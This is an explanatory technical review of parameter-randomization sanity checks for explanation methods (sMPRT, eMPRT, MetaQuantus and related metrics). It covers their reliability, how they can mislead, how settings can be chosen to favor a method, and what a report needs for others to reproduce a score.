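In their designers' tests, Efficient MPRT (eMPRT) was somewhat more reliable than the original MPRT on small networks, but only about as reliable on ImageNet. Smooth MPRT (sMPRT) improved on the original only slightly on average. There is hardly any independent evidence for either.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues presented both revisions in *Sanity Checks Revisited* at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. The revisions were meant to stop noisy maps from getting undeservedly good scores, a fault that Binder and colleagues had pointed out. The Quantus release notes on Ecosyste.ms list bug fixes for eMPRT in version 0.5.1 and one for sMPRT's handling of the explanation method's settings in version 0.5.3. Anyone relying on scores from before those releases should probably recompute them.

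### Smooth MPRT: average first, then compare

sMPRT makes $N$ copies of the input, adds fresh random noise to each, and averages the maps for all the copies. It does this for the trained network and again for the randomized one, then compares the two averages:

$$q_{\mathrm{sMPRT}}=\rho\left(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i,\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat e_{l,i}\right)$$

Here $e_i$ is the trained network's map for the $i$-th noisy copy, and $\hat e_{l,i}$ is the map for the same copy after randomization has reached layer $l$. The rest works as in the original test, so low similarity is still good.

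In principle, averaging could change a score dramatically. When noise with four times the signal's variance hides an unchanged signal, two single maps have a correlation of only 0.2. Averaging 50 maps with independent noise divides the noise variance by 50, and the correlation becomes

$$\frac{1}{1+4/50}\approx 0.93$$

The tester would now see that almost nothing had changed.

The measured effect was much smaller. Hedström and colleagues tested sMPRT on 1,000 ImageNet images with seven explanation methods, using SSIM and bottom-up randomization. With $N=50$, the similarity scores of gradient-based methods such as saliency and SmoothGrad rose strongly, while those of Guided Backpropagation and LRP-z+ barely moved. This fits the suspicion that noise had made the gradient methods look better than they were. But the largest SSIM gap between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16,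 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Roughly nine-tenths of the gap remained, so either this kind of noise was a minor cause or averaging removed only part of it.

They recommend $N=50$ after trying 1, 20, 50 and 300. The area under the similarity curve changed steeply up to 50 and only a little after that. This choice adds considerable computation, since a 41-step curve for ResNet-18 takes 2,100 maps per image instead of 42. SmoothGrad already averages 20 noisy copies for every map in their setup, so it would need 42,000 backward passes per image.

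The noise level is another new setting, and the paper is unclear about it. It cites SmoothGrad's rule, which measures noise as $\sigma/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$, the standard deviation as a share of the range of input values. A share of 0.2 means $\sigma=0.2\,(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$, but the paper gives the standard deviation as $0.2/(x_{\max}-x_{\min})$. This may only be a slip in the notation, but for inputs that run from −2 to 2, the two formulas give 0.8 and 0.05, so someone reimplementing the test from the paper could add 16 times too much or too little noise.

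A more basic objection is that sMPRT evaluates a different explanation from the one people will see. SmoothGrad also averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, so running sMPRT on the gradient is close to running the original test on SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues concede that this blurs the distinction between such methods, and that noisiness is arguably a property of the method, so removing it before evaluation could bias the result. A developer who plans to show users single gradient maps should want to know how noisy those maps are.

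### Efficient MPRT: has the map become more complex?

eMPRT drops the similarity measure altogether. It sorts the values in a map into $B$ bins, works out the share $p_i$ of pixels in each bin, and calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram:

$$\xi(e)=-\sum_{i=1}^{B}p_i\ln p_i$$

Entropy is 0 when every pixel falls into the same bin and reaches its maximum, $\ln B$, when the pixels are spread evenly over all the bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomizing the whole network:

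$$q_{\mathrm{eMPRT}}=\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

If a trained network's map has 70% of its pixels in one bin of a four-bin histogram and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94. If the randomized network's map has equal shares in all four bins, its entropy is 1.39, and the score is about 0.47. A higher score is better, which is the reverse of how the original test is usually read.

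Efficient MPRT needs only two maps per image. It also removes several of the disputed settings, because there is no layer order to choose and no separate normalization step, and the histogram keeps positive and negative values apart.

eMPRT also handles random attributions better. The original test gives them excellent scores, but under eMPRT they should score close to 0, because their values are already spread evenly over the bins and the entropy can hardly increase. An edge detector scores exactly 0 because its map stays the same.

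Hedström and colleagues compared how eMPRT and the original test ranked ten explanation methods and a random attribution. They used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on 300 ImageNet images, and LeNet, a small convolutional network, on 1,000 images each from MNIST and Fashion MNIST. The random attribution consistently ranked lower under eMPRT than under the original test, but in some settings LRP-ε (a version of LRP with a small stabilizing term), Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked slightly below it. In those settings, those methods' maps must have become barely more complex after randomization, or even simpler.

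The other ranks also changed a lot. Guided Backpropagation rose above the gradient and SmoothGrad, and no method led on all four tasks. Hedström and colleagues reasonably take this as grounds to question the 2018 preference for gradient methods, but the new ranking is no more trustworthy than the old one unless eMPRT's premise holds.

### Why should a random network need a more complex map?

A randomized classifier spreads its probabilities more evenly over the classes, so its output has higher entropy. The argument for eMPRT is that a faithful explanation of such a network should therefore contain less information, which Hedström and colleagues expect to appear as higher entropy in the map. They found that no method's maps reached the entropy expected of pure randomness and concluded that all the methods performed poorly in absolute terms.

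It is hard to see why the two entropies should change together. Output entropy measures how evenly the network spreads probability across classes, while the map's entropy depends on how many pixels share similar importance values. For example, if a linear model's score is $\sum_i w_i x_i$, its gradient map is the list of weights, which is as faithful as such an explanation can be. Randomizing the model by shuffling its weights changes the map almost everywhere, but the map still contains the same numbers. Its histogram is therefore identical and eMPRT is 0, the same score the edge detector got for ignoring the model.

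The histogram doesn't include pixel positions. Moving every highlight to another part of the image leaves the score at 0, and so does reversing every sign, at least if the bins reverse with the values. A score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the map has stayed the same, although a score clearly different from 0 does show that it has changed, unless the method is itself random.

Efficient MPRT scores also have a ceiling, because entropy can't exceed $\ln 100\approx 4.61$ with 100 bins. A map that starts at 4.0 can score at most 0.15, while one that starts at 2.0 can reach 1.30. Dividing by the starting entropy may therefore make scores less comparable between methods that start far apart, although Hedström and colleagues argue that it makes scores more comparable across methods. Guided Backpropagation produces sharp maps that probably start with fairly low entropy, and the higher ceiling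 could explain part of its rise in the rankings.

The number of bins matters for the same reason. Hedström and colleagues chose 100 because it worked well across their tasks, after two standard rules for choosing bins gave inconsistent results. PnPXAI uses 10 by default in its histogram-based complexity metric. For a smooth histogram, going from 100 bins to 10 lowers the entropy by roughly $\ln 10\approx 2.3$. Entropies of 3.5 and 4.0 would then fall to about 1.2 and 1.7, and the eMPRT score would rise from 0.14 to 0.42 without any change in the maps.

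Extreme pixel values could also distort the score. The paper describes the histogram as implicitly normalizing the map, which suggests that the bins span the map's full range of values. Suppose a large map has normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, running from −4 to 4. With 100 bins, its entropy is about 3.9. If randomization changed only one pixel, to 40, the bins would become 5.5 times as wide, the entropy would drop to about 2.2, and the score would be −0.43. Binder and colleagues had criticized the original test's normalization for the same dependence on extreme values.

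Hedström and colleagues themselves say that eMPRT may vary with the task, such as with the size of the objects in the images. Quantus' guidelines also use entropy as their example of a complexity measure that may not capture what its designers intended.

### How MetaQuantus tests a metric

Because the correct explanations are usually unknown, *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer et al., 2023) instead tests whether a metric behaves consistently. The paper's library, MetaQuantus, perturbs the input images in one test and the network's weights in another, then measures the effect on the metric's scores.

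A minor perturbation leaves the predicted class unchanged, so the scores should barely change. A disruptive perturbation changes the predicted class, so the scores should get worse. To perturb the weights, the library multiplies each one by a random number with a mean of 1. The paper suggests a standard deviation of 0.001 for a minor perturbation and 2 for a disruptive one.

MetaQuantus calculates four numbers between 0 and 1:

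| | After minor perturbation | After disruptive perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of scores | Average p-value from a test comparing scores before and after | 1 minus that p-value |
| Consistency of rankings | Share of explanation methods that keep their rank | Share of scores that get worse |

The average of all four is the meta-consistency score, and the published comparisons average it again over the input test and the weight test.

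Hedström and colleagues checked the library with a metric that always returned the same scores. It received the maximum score for both kinds of stability and zero for reacting to disruption, so its meta-consistency was 0.5. A score of 0.6 is therefore not far above what a metric can get without using the explanations. Even a very good metric might stop near 0.875, because p-values average about 0.5 when a minor perturbation causes only random variation in the scores.

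The disruptive half of the evaluation also rests on the questionable assumption that the parameter test's scores should get worse after disruptive noise. An explanation method that correctly describes a badly disrupted network is still correct, so there is no obvious reason for its score to get worse. On a dataset of MNIST digits pasted onto small photographs, scores got worse in only 39% of cases after disruptive noise in the input, and in 34% after disruptive noise in the weights.

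The 2023 paper compared the two original randomization tests on four datasets, using Spearman correlation for both and averaging the parameter test over the layers:

| Dataset | Parameter test | Random logit test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.697 | 0.604 |
| MNIST | 0.583 | 0.666 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.570 | 0.689 |
| MNIST digits on photographs | 0.657 | 0.713 |

The parameter test was more reliable on ImageNet and the random logit test was more reliable everywhere else, so neither is more reliable in general. Randomization metrics did well overall, and only robustness metrics did similarly well. Hedström and colleagues suggest that the random element in both kinds of metric may help. They also warn that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid, as its results can be consistent but wrong.

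### The 2024 comparison

To evaluate the revised tests, Hedström and colleagues ran MetaQuantus on four combinations of dataset and network, each with four groups of two to five explanation methods, for a total of 16 settings. They applied five perturbations in each setting and repeated the whole procedure three times. For the original test and sMPRT, they used only the scores for the fully randomized network, so the comparison doesn't show how reliable the layer-by-layer curves are.

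eMPRT had the highest mean in nine settings, sMPRT in seven and the original in none. This sounds decisive, but all the means lie between about 0.52 and 0.74, and most of the differences are small. Averaging the published means over the four groups of methods gives:

| Dataset and network | eMPRT | sMPRT | Original test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.675 | 0.592 | 0.572 |
| Fashion MNIST, LeNet | 0.661 | 0.637 | 0.628 |
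| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.640 | 0.649 | 0.645 |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | 0.610 | 0.621 | 0.602 |
| All 16 settings | 0.647 | 0.624 | 0.611 |

Nearly all of eMPRT's advantage comes from LeNet. On ImageNet it averages 0.625, against 0.623 for the original MPRT, and sMPRT scores slightly better than both. The gap between the best and second-best scores was larger than either metric's standard deviation in only three of the 16 settings, all of them on LeNet with eMPRT scoring best.

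One of eMPRT's nine wins is also doubtful. For one group of methods on ResNet-18, eMPRT scores 0.709 and the original 0.691 in the main results, but a plot in the supplement shows 0.700 for eMPRT and 0.705 for the original.

Each revision did worse than the original in four settings. For sMPRT, these were the four settings with the group of saliency, LRP-z+ and gradient×input. The cause isn't clear, but the pattern suggests that the benefit of averaging depends on which methods a researcher compares.

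The choice of explanation methods often mattered more than the choice of test. On ResNet-18, eMPRT's mean ranged from 0.577 to 0.709 depending on the group of methods, while the three tests never differed by more than 0.051 within a group. The 2023 paper found that the set of methods had limited influence on meta-consistency, but these results make that finding hard to rely on when metrics differ by so little.

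The evaluation was also not independent. Anna Hedström and Marina Höhne co-authored Quantus, MetaQuantus and both revisions of MPRT. They made their code public and kept the perturbation settings from the 2023 paper, which left less room to tune the evaluation in favor of the new tests. An outside group might still have chosen different criteria. For example, it could have built explanation methods that depend on the weights to a known degree and checked whether each test ranked them correctly.

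### Evidence from outside the group

Later studies have applied these tests more often than they have evaluated them. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, a 2025 study of satellite and aerial image classification, uses eMPRT and the random logit test as its two randomization metrics. It warns that the random logit test can give misleadingly high similarity when labels depend on each other. But because eMPRT is the only parameter randomization test it uses, the study can't show whether eMPRT improves on the original MPRT.

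*Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) used the original MPRT in Quantus, even though the revisions were already available. Its method explains why a model places two inputs, such as pictures of a bee and a fly, near each other or far apart in its internal representation. Spearman correlations were low as soon as the first layer was randomized, in all three layer orders. This is good evidence that the method does not completely ignore the weights, but noise could still account for some of the drop.

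*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of neural networks that model the Earth's weather and climate, offers a more promising alternative. It randomizes the network with five different seeds, then compares the trained network's map with the random networks' maps, and the random networks' maps with one another. The similarity among the random networks' maps serves as a baseline, because it can't come from anything the trained network learned.

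In a case study of Hurricane Laura, the trained network's Integrated Gradients maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to one another. The results were much the same for 50 randomly chosen predictions and for the 50 with the largest errors. Training had therefore changed the maps by more than a new set of random weights would.

This comparison handles both random attributions and edge detectors. Both correlations would be near 0 for a random attribution and 1 for an edge detector, so neither method would show a difference between trained and random networks. With five seeds, the comparison needs six maps per input, far fewer than sMPRT. It can still miss a good explanation. If a method's signed maps for different random networks are unrelated to one another and to the trained network's map, both correlations will be near 0, and the method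 will score no better than a random attribution.

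## How are randomization scores combined with other metrics and reported?

Many evaluations list a randomization score beside scores for faithfulness, robustness and complexity, then rank explanation methods on all the scores together. Randomization tests are badly suited to this because they can show that a method ignores the model's weights, but are weak evidence for preferring one passing method to another. A ranking may also treat higher randomization scores as better when they are worse, or the reverse, and readers can't check for this unless the paper reports how the score was computed and interpreted.

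### High, low or close to zero

Hedström and colleagues label Quantus' randomization category "higher is better", which is right for eMPRT but not for the ordinary MPRT, whose similarity scores should be low. They tell users to read each metric's documentation, and a user who relied on the category label alone would mistake a high MPRT score for a good result.

Suppose a tester ranks three methods on three other metrics and adds up the ranks, so that the lowest total is best. The tester then adds the parameter test as a fourth metric:

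| Method | Rank sum on three metrics | Similarity after randomization | Total if low similarity is good | Total if high similarity is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.5 | 5 + 3 = 8 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| B | 6 | 0.1 | 6 + 1 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| C | 7 | 0.3 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 + 2 = 9 |

B wins with a total of 7 when the table is read correctly. If the direction is reversed, A wins with 6, and a reader can't detect the mistake from the totals.

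If the check were pass-or-fail and all three methods passed, the fourth column would no longer count and A would win with 5. B overtakes A in the correct table only because B's score of 0.1 is lower than A's 0.5, and noise in B's maps could explain that difference.

Adding ranks can also hide a failure. If an edge detector, which doesn't use the model, came first on the other three metrics and last on the parameter test, its ranks would total 1 + 1 + 1 + 3 = 6. Neither of the other two methods could total less than 2 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the edge detector would rank first overall.

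"Lower is better" is not a safe rule either. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a paper from May 2026 that describes attribution methods as games played backward through a network, includes a parameter test on ResNet-50. Its Spearman correlations produce four different answers to the question of which method did best:

| Rule | Best method | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | Integrated Gradients | 0.277 |
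| Lowest score | Grad-CAM++ | −0.502 |
| Score closest to zero | LIME and KernelSHAP | 0.000 |
| Score closest to zero, ignoring constant maps | Grad-CAM | 0.020 |

Maps from Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, were partly reversed between the trained and random networks, so they were still related. LIME and KernelSHAP hide patches of the image and estimate how much each patch matters to the output. The fully randomized network's output no longer depended on the patches, so both methods produced constant maps, for which the paper sets the correlation to zero by convention. *Playing the Network Backward* uses the last rule in the table, the most sensible of the four.

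### Putting every metric on one scale

The climate-science study that uses five of Quantus' six categories takes more care over direction. Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, convert every metric to a skill score, a measure from weather forecasting:

$$S=\frac{q-q_r}{q^*-q_r}$$

Here $q$ is the method's score, $q_r$ the score of a random attribution and $q^*$ the perfect score. A skill of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than random, whether the original metric treats high or low scores as good. For example, if low scores are good and 0 is perfect, a method that scores 0.2 when a random attribution scores 0.8 has a skill of 0.75.

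This works less well for randomization tests. A fresh random map for each model would have a similarity close to 0, and the formula would then divide by almost 0. Bommer and colleagues want a reference that violates each property as badly as possible, which suggests using the same random map before and after randomization. That reference would have a similarity of 1, so a method's skill would be 1 minus the method's similarity. A negative correlation would still be a problem, since −0.5 would give a skill of 1.5, above the perfect score of 1.

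One study trained two networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, to recognize the decade of a simulated global temperature map. For the fully connected network, it scored nine explanation methods on two metrics for each of five properties and averaged each score over 50 maps. The parameter randomization test used Spearman correlation averaged over the layers.

All nine methods had similar robustness, with skills between 0.85 and 0.93. Integrated Gradients, gradient×input and LRP-z (a version of LRP that keeps positive and negative contributions) were the most faithful, with skills of up to 0.6. The plain gradient and three methods that average it over noisy inputs or weights were less faithful but did better on the parameter test, with skills from 0.58 to 0.99.

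Part of that second difference may depend little on the weights, because the more faithful methods multiply by the input, which can keep their maps similar after randomization.

Skill scores on the random logit test were only 0.10 to 0.58. The classes were decades in a steadily warming climate, so neighboring classes share much of their evidence. Bommer and colleagues recommend the test for clearly separate classes. A version of LRP that passes back only positive contributions did worst on both randomization metrics, as Sixt and colleagues' theory would predict.

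They chose LRP-z, even though they had listed dependence on the weights as a desired property. They suggest also running SmoothGrad because it does better on randomization. This compromise is reasonable if every method passed, but they set no threshold for passing. If the reference similarity was 1, a skill of 0.58 means an average similarity of 0.42, which a stricter tester might call a failure.

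Even careful authors can misstate what a better randomization score means. One sentence in the paper links the gradient methods' better scores to lower susceptibility to parameter changes. A better score should mean higher susceptibility, as correctly stated in the paper's conclusion.

### Metrics that overlap

Adding up columns makes most sense when each one measures something different. Noise affects at least two of them, and in opposite directions. Suppose again that a map consists of a signal with variance $\sigma_s^2$ and noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, both with a mean of zero, and that a tiny change to the input replaces the noise but leaves the signal alone. For a large map, the relative change that a robustness metric records is about

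$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_n^2}}$$

The robustness score is 1.26 for a map with four times as much noise variance as signal variance and 0.63 for one with a quarter as much, so the noisier map is twice as bad on robustness. In the parameter test, where lower similarity is better, the same two maps would have similarities of 0.2 and 0.8 even if randomization left the signal intact, so the noisier map would score much better.

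For the vision transformer (ViT-B/16) in *Playing the Network Backward*, the gradient had the Spearman correlation closest to zero after randomization (−0.003) but the worst maximum sensitivity in the main comparison (1.290). The paper's reference version of LRP had the highest correlation (0.454) and the best maximum sensitivity (0.166).

The methods between these two extremes don't show the same pattern. Another version of LRP did well on both metrics, scoring 0.027 on the parameter test and 0.300 on maximum sensitivity. For the nine methods with both scores, the rank correlation between distance from zero in the parameter test and maximum sensitivity is only −0.25, and it is +0.61 without the two extreme methods. Noise may well explain the gradient's results, but these scores don't support a general trade-off between the two properties.

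Including both kinds of metric in an evaluation partly cancels the effect of noise, but only by accident. The balance depends on how many of each kind the tester happens to include.

Replacing the original test with eMPRT creates a different overlap, because a common complexity metric also uses entropy. The metric, which Bommer and colleagues used, first turns the map into shares of the total importance:

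$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{|e_i|}{\sum_j|e_j|}$$

Low entropy means that a few pixels hold most of the importance. This measure can disagree completely with eMPRT's histogram entropy:

| Map | Entropy of importance shares | Entropy of histogram |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0,0,0)$ | 0 | 0.56 |
| $(0.25,0.25,0.25,0.25)$ | 1.39 | 0 |

The entropies used by complexity and eMPRT will more often agree on a typical photograph. If a sharp map has a few bright pixels and thousands close to zero, its complexity entropy is low because most of the importance is in a few pixels, and its eMPRT entropy is low because most pixels fall into one bin. The map does well on complexity, and its low starting entropy leaves more room for a rise in eMPRT. A method with sharp maps could therefore get credit for sharpness under both metrics.

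### Evaluations without a randomization test

Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) left randomization metrics out of LATEC, the benchmark they present in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*. LATEC applies 17 explanation methods and 20 metrics to images, 3D volumes and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. All 20 metrics concern faithfulness, robustness or complexity, which they treat as the three key criteria. They picked metrics that widely used libraries implement, and the parameter randomization test would also have met that condition.

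LATEC ranks the 17 methods without checking whether their maps depend on the networks' weights. They include Guided Backpropagation, the best-known failure of the 2018 tests, and Expected Gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that performed best overall. Klein and colleagues published all 326,790 of their maps, but adding the test later would also require randomizing the networks and computing a second set of maps.

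Their criticism of combined scores still applies to randomization. They object to averaging metrics with different ranges or interpretations, such as correlations and distances. They also found that metrics for the same criterion often give conflicting results. For gradient×input and three other methods, the metrics' rankings varied significantly less than random rankings in only about 27% of cases.

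Another approach is to rank the explanation methods on each metric, then report each method's mean rank with its standard deviation to show how much the metrics disagree. Ranking removes differences in scale, but it first requires establishing whether higher or lower scores are better on each metric.

Complexity metrics have rated Grad-CAM and similar methods as more complex than others, even though these methods produce compact-looking maps, because the metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore its neighbors. eMPRT's histogram also ignores where pixels are, so eMPRT may score such maps incorrectly in a similar way.

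*Evaluate with the Inverse* (Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne, 2025) compares each explanation with its inverse, which is meant to be a better reference point than a random attribution. The inverse gives the lowest value to the most important feature, the second-lowest to the next, and so on. For example, the inverse of $(0.1,-0.1,9,4)$ is $(4,9,-0.1,0.1)$. The difference between the quality scores of the explanation and its inverse shows how much the order of the features matters.

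In one experiment, researchers used a faithfulness metric to score all 3,628,800 possible orderings of a dataset's ten features for each of five inputs. Ranking explanations by the difference between their score and their inverse's score gave the same order as the original metric for 85% of pairs. Comparing explanations with random attributions instead required more than six random attributions to reach the same level of agreement.

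Eiras-Franco and colleagues did not run this comparison for randomization metrics. They point out that these metrics evaluate an explanation method, whereas a random attribution doesn't come from the method. Comparing against the inverse attribution would probably add little anyway. Inverting the maps from both the trained and the randomized network leaves their Spearman correlation unchanged, so the difference between the original and inverse scores is always zero. Inverting only one map changes the correlation's sign, so the difference is twice the original score.

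Tables that combine metric categories place scores that measure different things side by side. A faithfulness score measures how well one map fits one trained model, while a parameter-test score measures how much a method's maps differ between the trained model and a randomized copy made only for the test.

Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, discuss randomization tests as sanity checks but don't run any. They consider failing such a check to be evidence of a problem, but don't think passing it is enough to establish trust. Their own metrics measure much the same thing as the random logit test, which is whether a map separates the evidence for different classes.

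The test uses a square of four photographs, two of them from the class to be explained, and measures how much of the positive importance falls on those two. Unlike the random logit test, it has a natural reference point of about 0.5, because a map that only traced edges would put about half its importance on the two photographs from that class.

Fresz and colleagues tested explanation methods on two networks with 10,000 ImageNet mosaics. LIME had the best average score on ResNet-50 but only the fifth best on VGG-11. B-cos networks, which are designed to produce their own explanations, scored well on the metric for positive importance but close to 0 on the one for negative importance, because they assigned almost no negative importance. A combined score could therefore favor or penalize them depending on which of the two metrics it included. A useless map can also score perfectly on the mosaics,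 for example by highlighting a single pixel in the right photograph.

### Choosing settings to favor a method

Hedström and colleagues wrote in the Quantus paper that people in the field knew from practice how strongly settings affect scores, but hadn't yet acknowledged it publicly. So they added warnings, checks and user guidelines to the library.

Quantus' guidelines list three choices that usually make a large difference: how to perturb the input, whether and how to normalize the maps, and whether to keep signs. They omit layer order and the similarity measure, which the parameter test's own warning covers. That warning appears only to the person running the test, who can turn it off, so readers of the published result don't see it.

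According to the guidelines, users should also make sure the model is well trained. This matters for the parameter test because a barely trained network is already close to a random one, so even a good method's maps might change very little.

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, showed what a less scrupulous tester could do with this freedom. They evaluated LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP with a faithfulness metric much like Pixel Flipping, where lower scores are better. They allowed only common settings: three step sizes, three ways of replacing pixels, and normalization on or off, for 18 combinations in all. On MNIST, changing the replacement was enough to move LRP from last place to first:

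| Method | Uniform noise | Blurring |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | 19.31 |
| Saliency | 20.23 | 22.96 |
| KernelSHAP | 23.94 | 24.87 |

They then searched for the settings that most favored each method. On a set of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods rank first. On ImageNet, Saliency ranked first whichever method they tried to favor, but they could reduce its lead over KernelSHAP from 3.79 to 0.45.

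Wickstrøm and colleagues tested only faithfulness metrics and left randomization for future work. The parameter test leaves at least as much room to choose settings. Three layer orders, two similarity measures, signs kept or dropped, and either the last value or the average already make 24 combinations, though a few give much the same result. In the earlier four-layer network example, switching between the last value and the average was enough to change which method looked better.

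To address this, they rank the methods under every reasonable combination of settings and average the ranks. Across their four datasets, on a scale where 0 is best, LRP averaged 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41. The standard deviations ranged from 0.14 to 0.31, so the gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is weak evidence that LRP is better.

Averaging ranks across settings makes it harder to make a method rank well by picking one convenient setting, but it takes much more computation, and a tester can still influence the result by choosing which settings count as "reasonable". The average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Averaging can't remove a bias that all the settings share. In randomization tests, for example, noisy maps do well with both Spearman correlation and SSIM.

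### What a reader needs to reproduce a score

Incomplete reporting has already affected the toolkits. Quantus' developers explain that researchers who proposed metrics often didn't publish their code, sometimes didn't define the metrics mathematically, and left out settings. The developers had to fill these gaps with their own interpretations, which later users rely on.

Descriptions of the parameter test can be ambiguous about how the software altered the network. Bommer and colleagues describe the altered network as the trained weights plus noise. Re-initialization erases the trained weights, whereas adding a small amount of noise would leave most of what the network learned in place. Readers who don't know which one the software used could easily misjudge a similarity of 0.4.

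*Playing the Network Backward* describes its parameter test in unusual detail. The test randomizes layers from the output to the input, and the paper reports the final similarity, averaged over 565 images. New weights come from Kaiming initialization, a standard method that scales them to the size of the layer. Normalization layers and parts of the transformer, including the weights that compute its attention, keep their trained values. The paper's "fully randomized" transformer therefore retains much of what it learned, which could raise the similarity scores.

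The paper uses two similarity measures. One is Spearman correlation on absolute values, and the other compares the directions of edges in the two maps. On VGG-16, they sometimes disagree sharply:

| Method | Spearman correlation | Edge-direction correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.013 | 0.009 |
| Grad-CAM | −0.007 | 0.069 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.075 | 0.868 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.864 |
| LRP-ε | 0.341 | 0.457 |

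KernelSHAP would pass on the first measure and fail on the second because it divides the image into patches that follow visible edges. Randomization changes the importance of the patches but not their outlines. A paper that reported only one of these numbers would leave out either the change in importance or the unchanged outlines.

*Playing the Network Backward* deliberately omits SSIM, citing Binder and colleagues on the features that survive top-down randomization. The same features can also raise a Spearman correlation, so this isn't a strong reason to single out SSIM. Reporting the score only after randomizing the last layer probably addresses the problem better.

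The paper also introduces a test that compares the paths by which importance travels back through the network, instead of the finished maps. As a reference for complete change, it reports the average distance between two independently randomized networks over 500 trials, which ranged from 0.94 to 1.00 depending on the network and the type of path. A similar reference would help readers interpret map similarities, and GNN-VIEW provides one by comparing random networks with each other. The Distance Explainer study also usefully reports all three layer orders. These papers are too few to establish what is usual in the field, but they do show that this information fits easily into an appendix.

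To reproduce a parameter-test score, a reader needs the following settings. The right-hand column shows how the May 2026 paper deals with each.

| Setting | *Playing the Network Backward* |
|---|---|
| Software and release | Cites the 2023 Quantus paper for its other metrics, which doesn't identify a release |
| Trained model | Named public versions of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 |
| Images | 565 from a 50-class subset of ImageNet-S |
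| Explanation method and its settings | Listed for each method |
| Layers randomized, and their order | Convolutional and linear layers, from output to input |
| Parts that keep trained values | Normalization layers, attention weights and embeddings |
| New weights | Kaiming normal, with biases drawn separately |
| Seed and number of random draws | Not given with the description of the test |
| Signs | Absolute values for Spearman correlation |
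| Normalization | Makes no difference to Spearman correlation |
| Similarity measure | Spearman correlation and edge directions |
| Treatment of constant maps | Similarity set to zero |
| Summary of the curve | Value after the last layer |
| Direction | Closest to zero is best |

Reports also need to include the number of noisy copies and the noise level for sMPRT, and the number of histogram bins for eMPRT. For the random logit test, they need to specify which class the tester explained first, how the software drew the other class, and whether the explained outputs were logits or probabilities.
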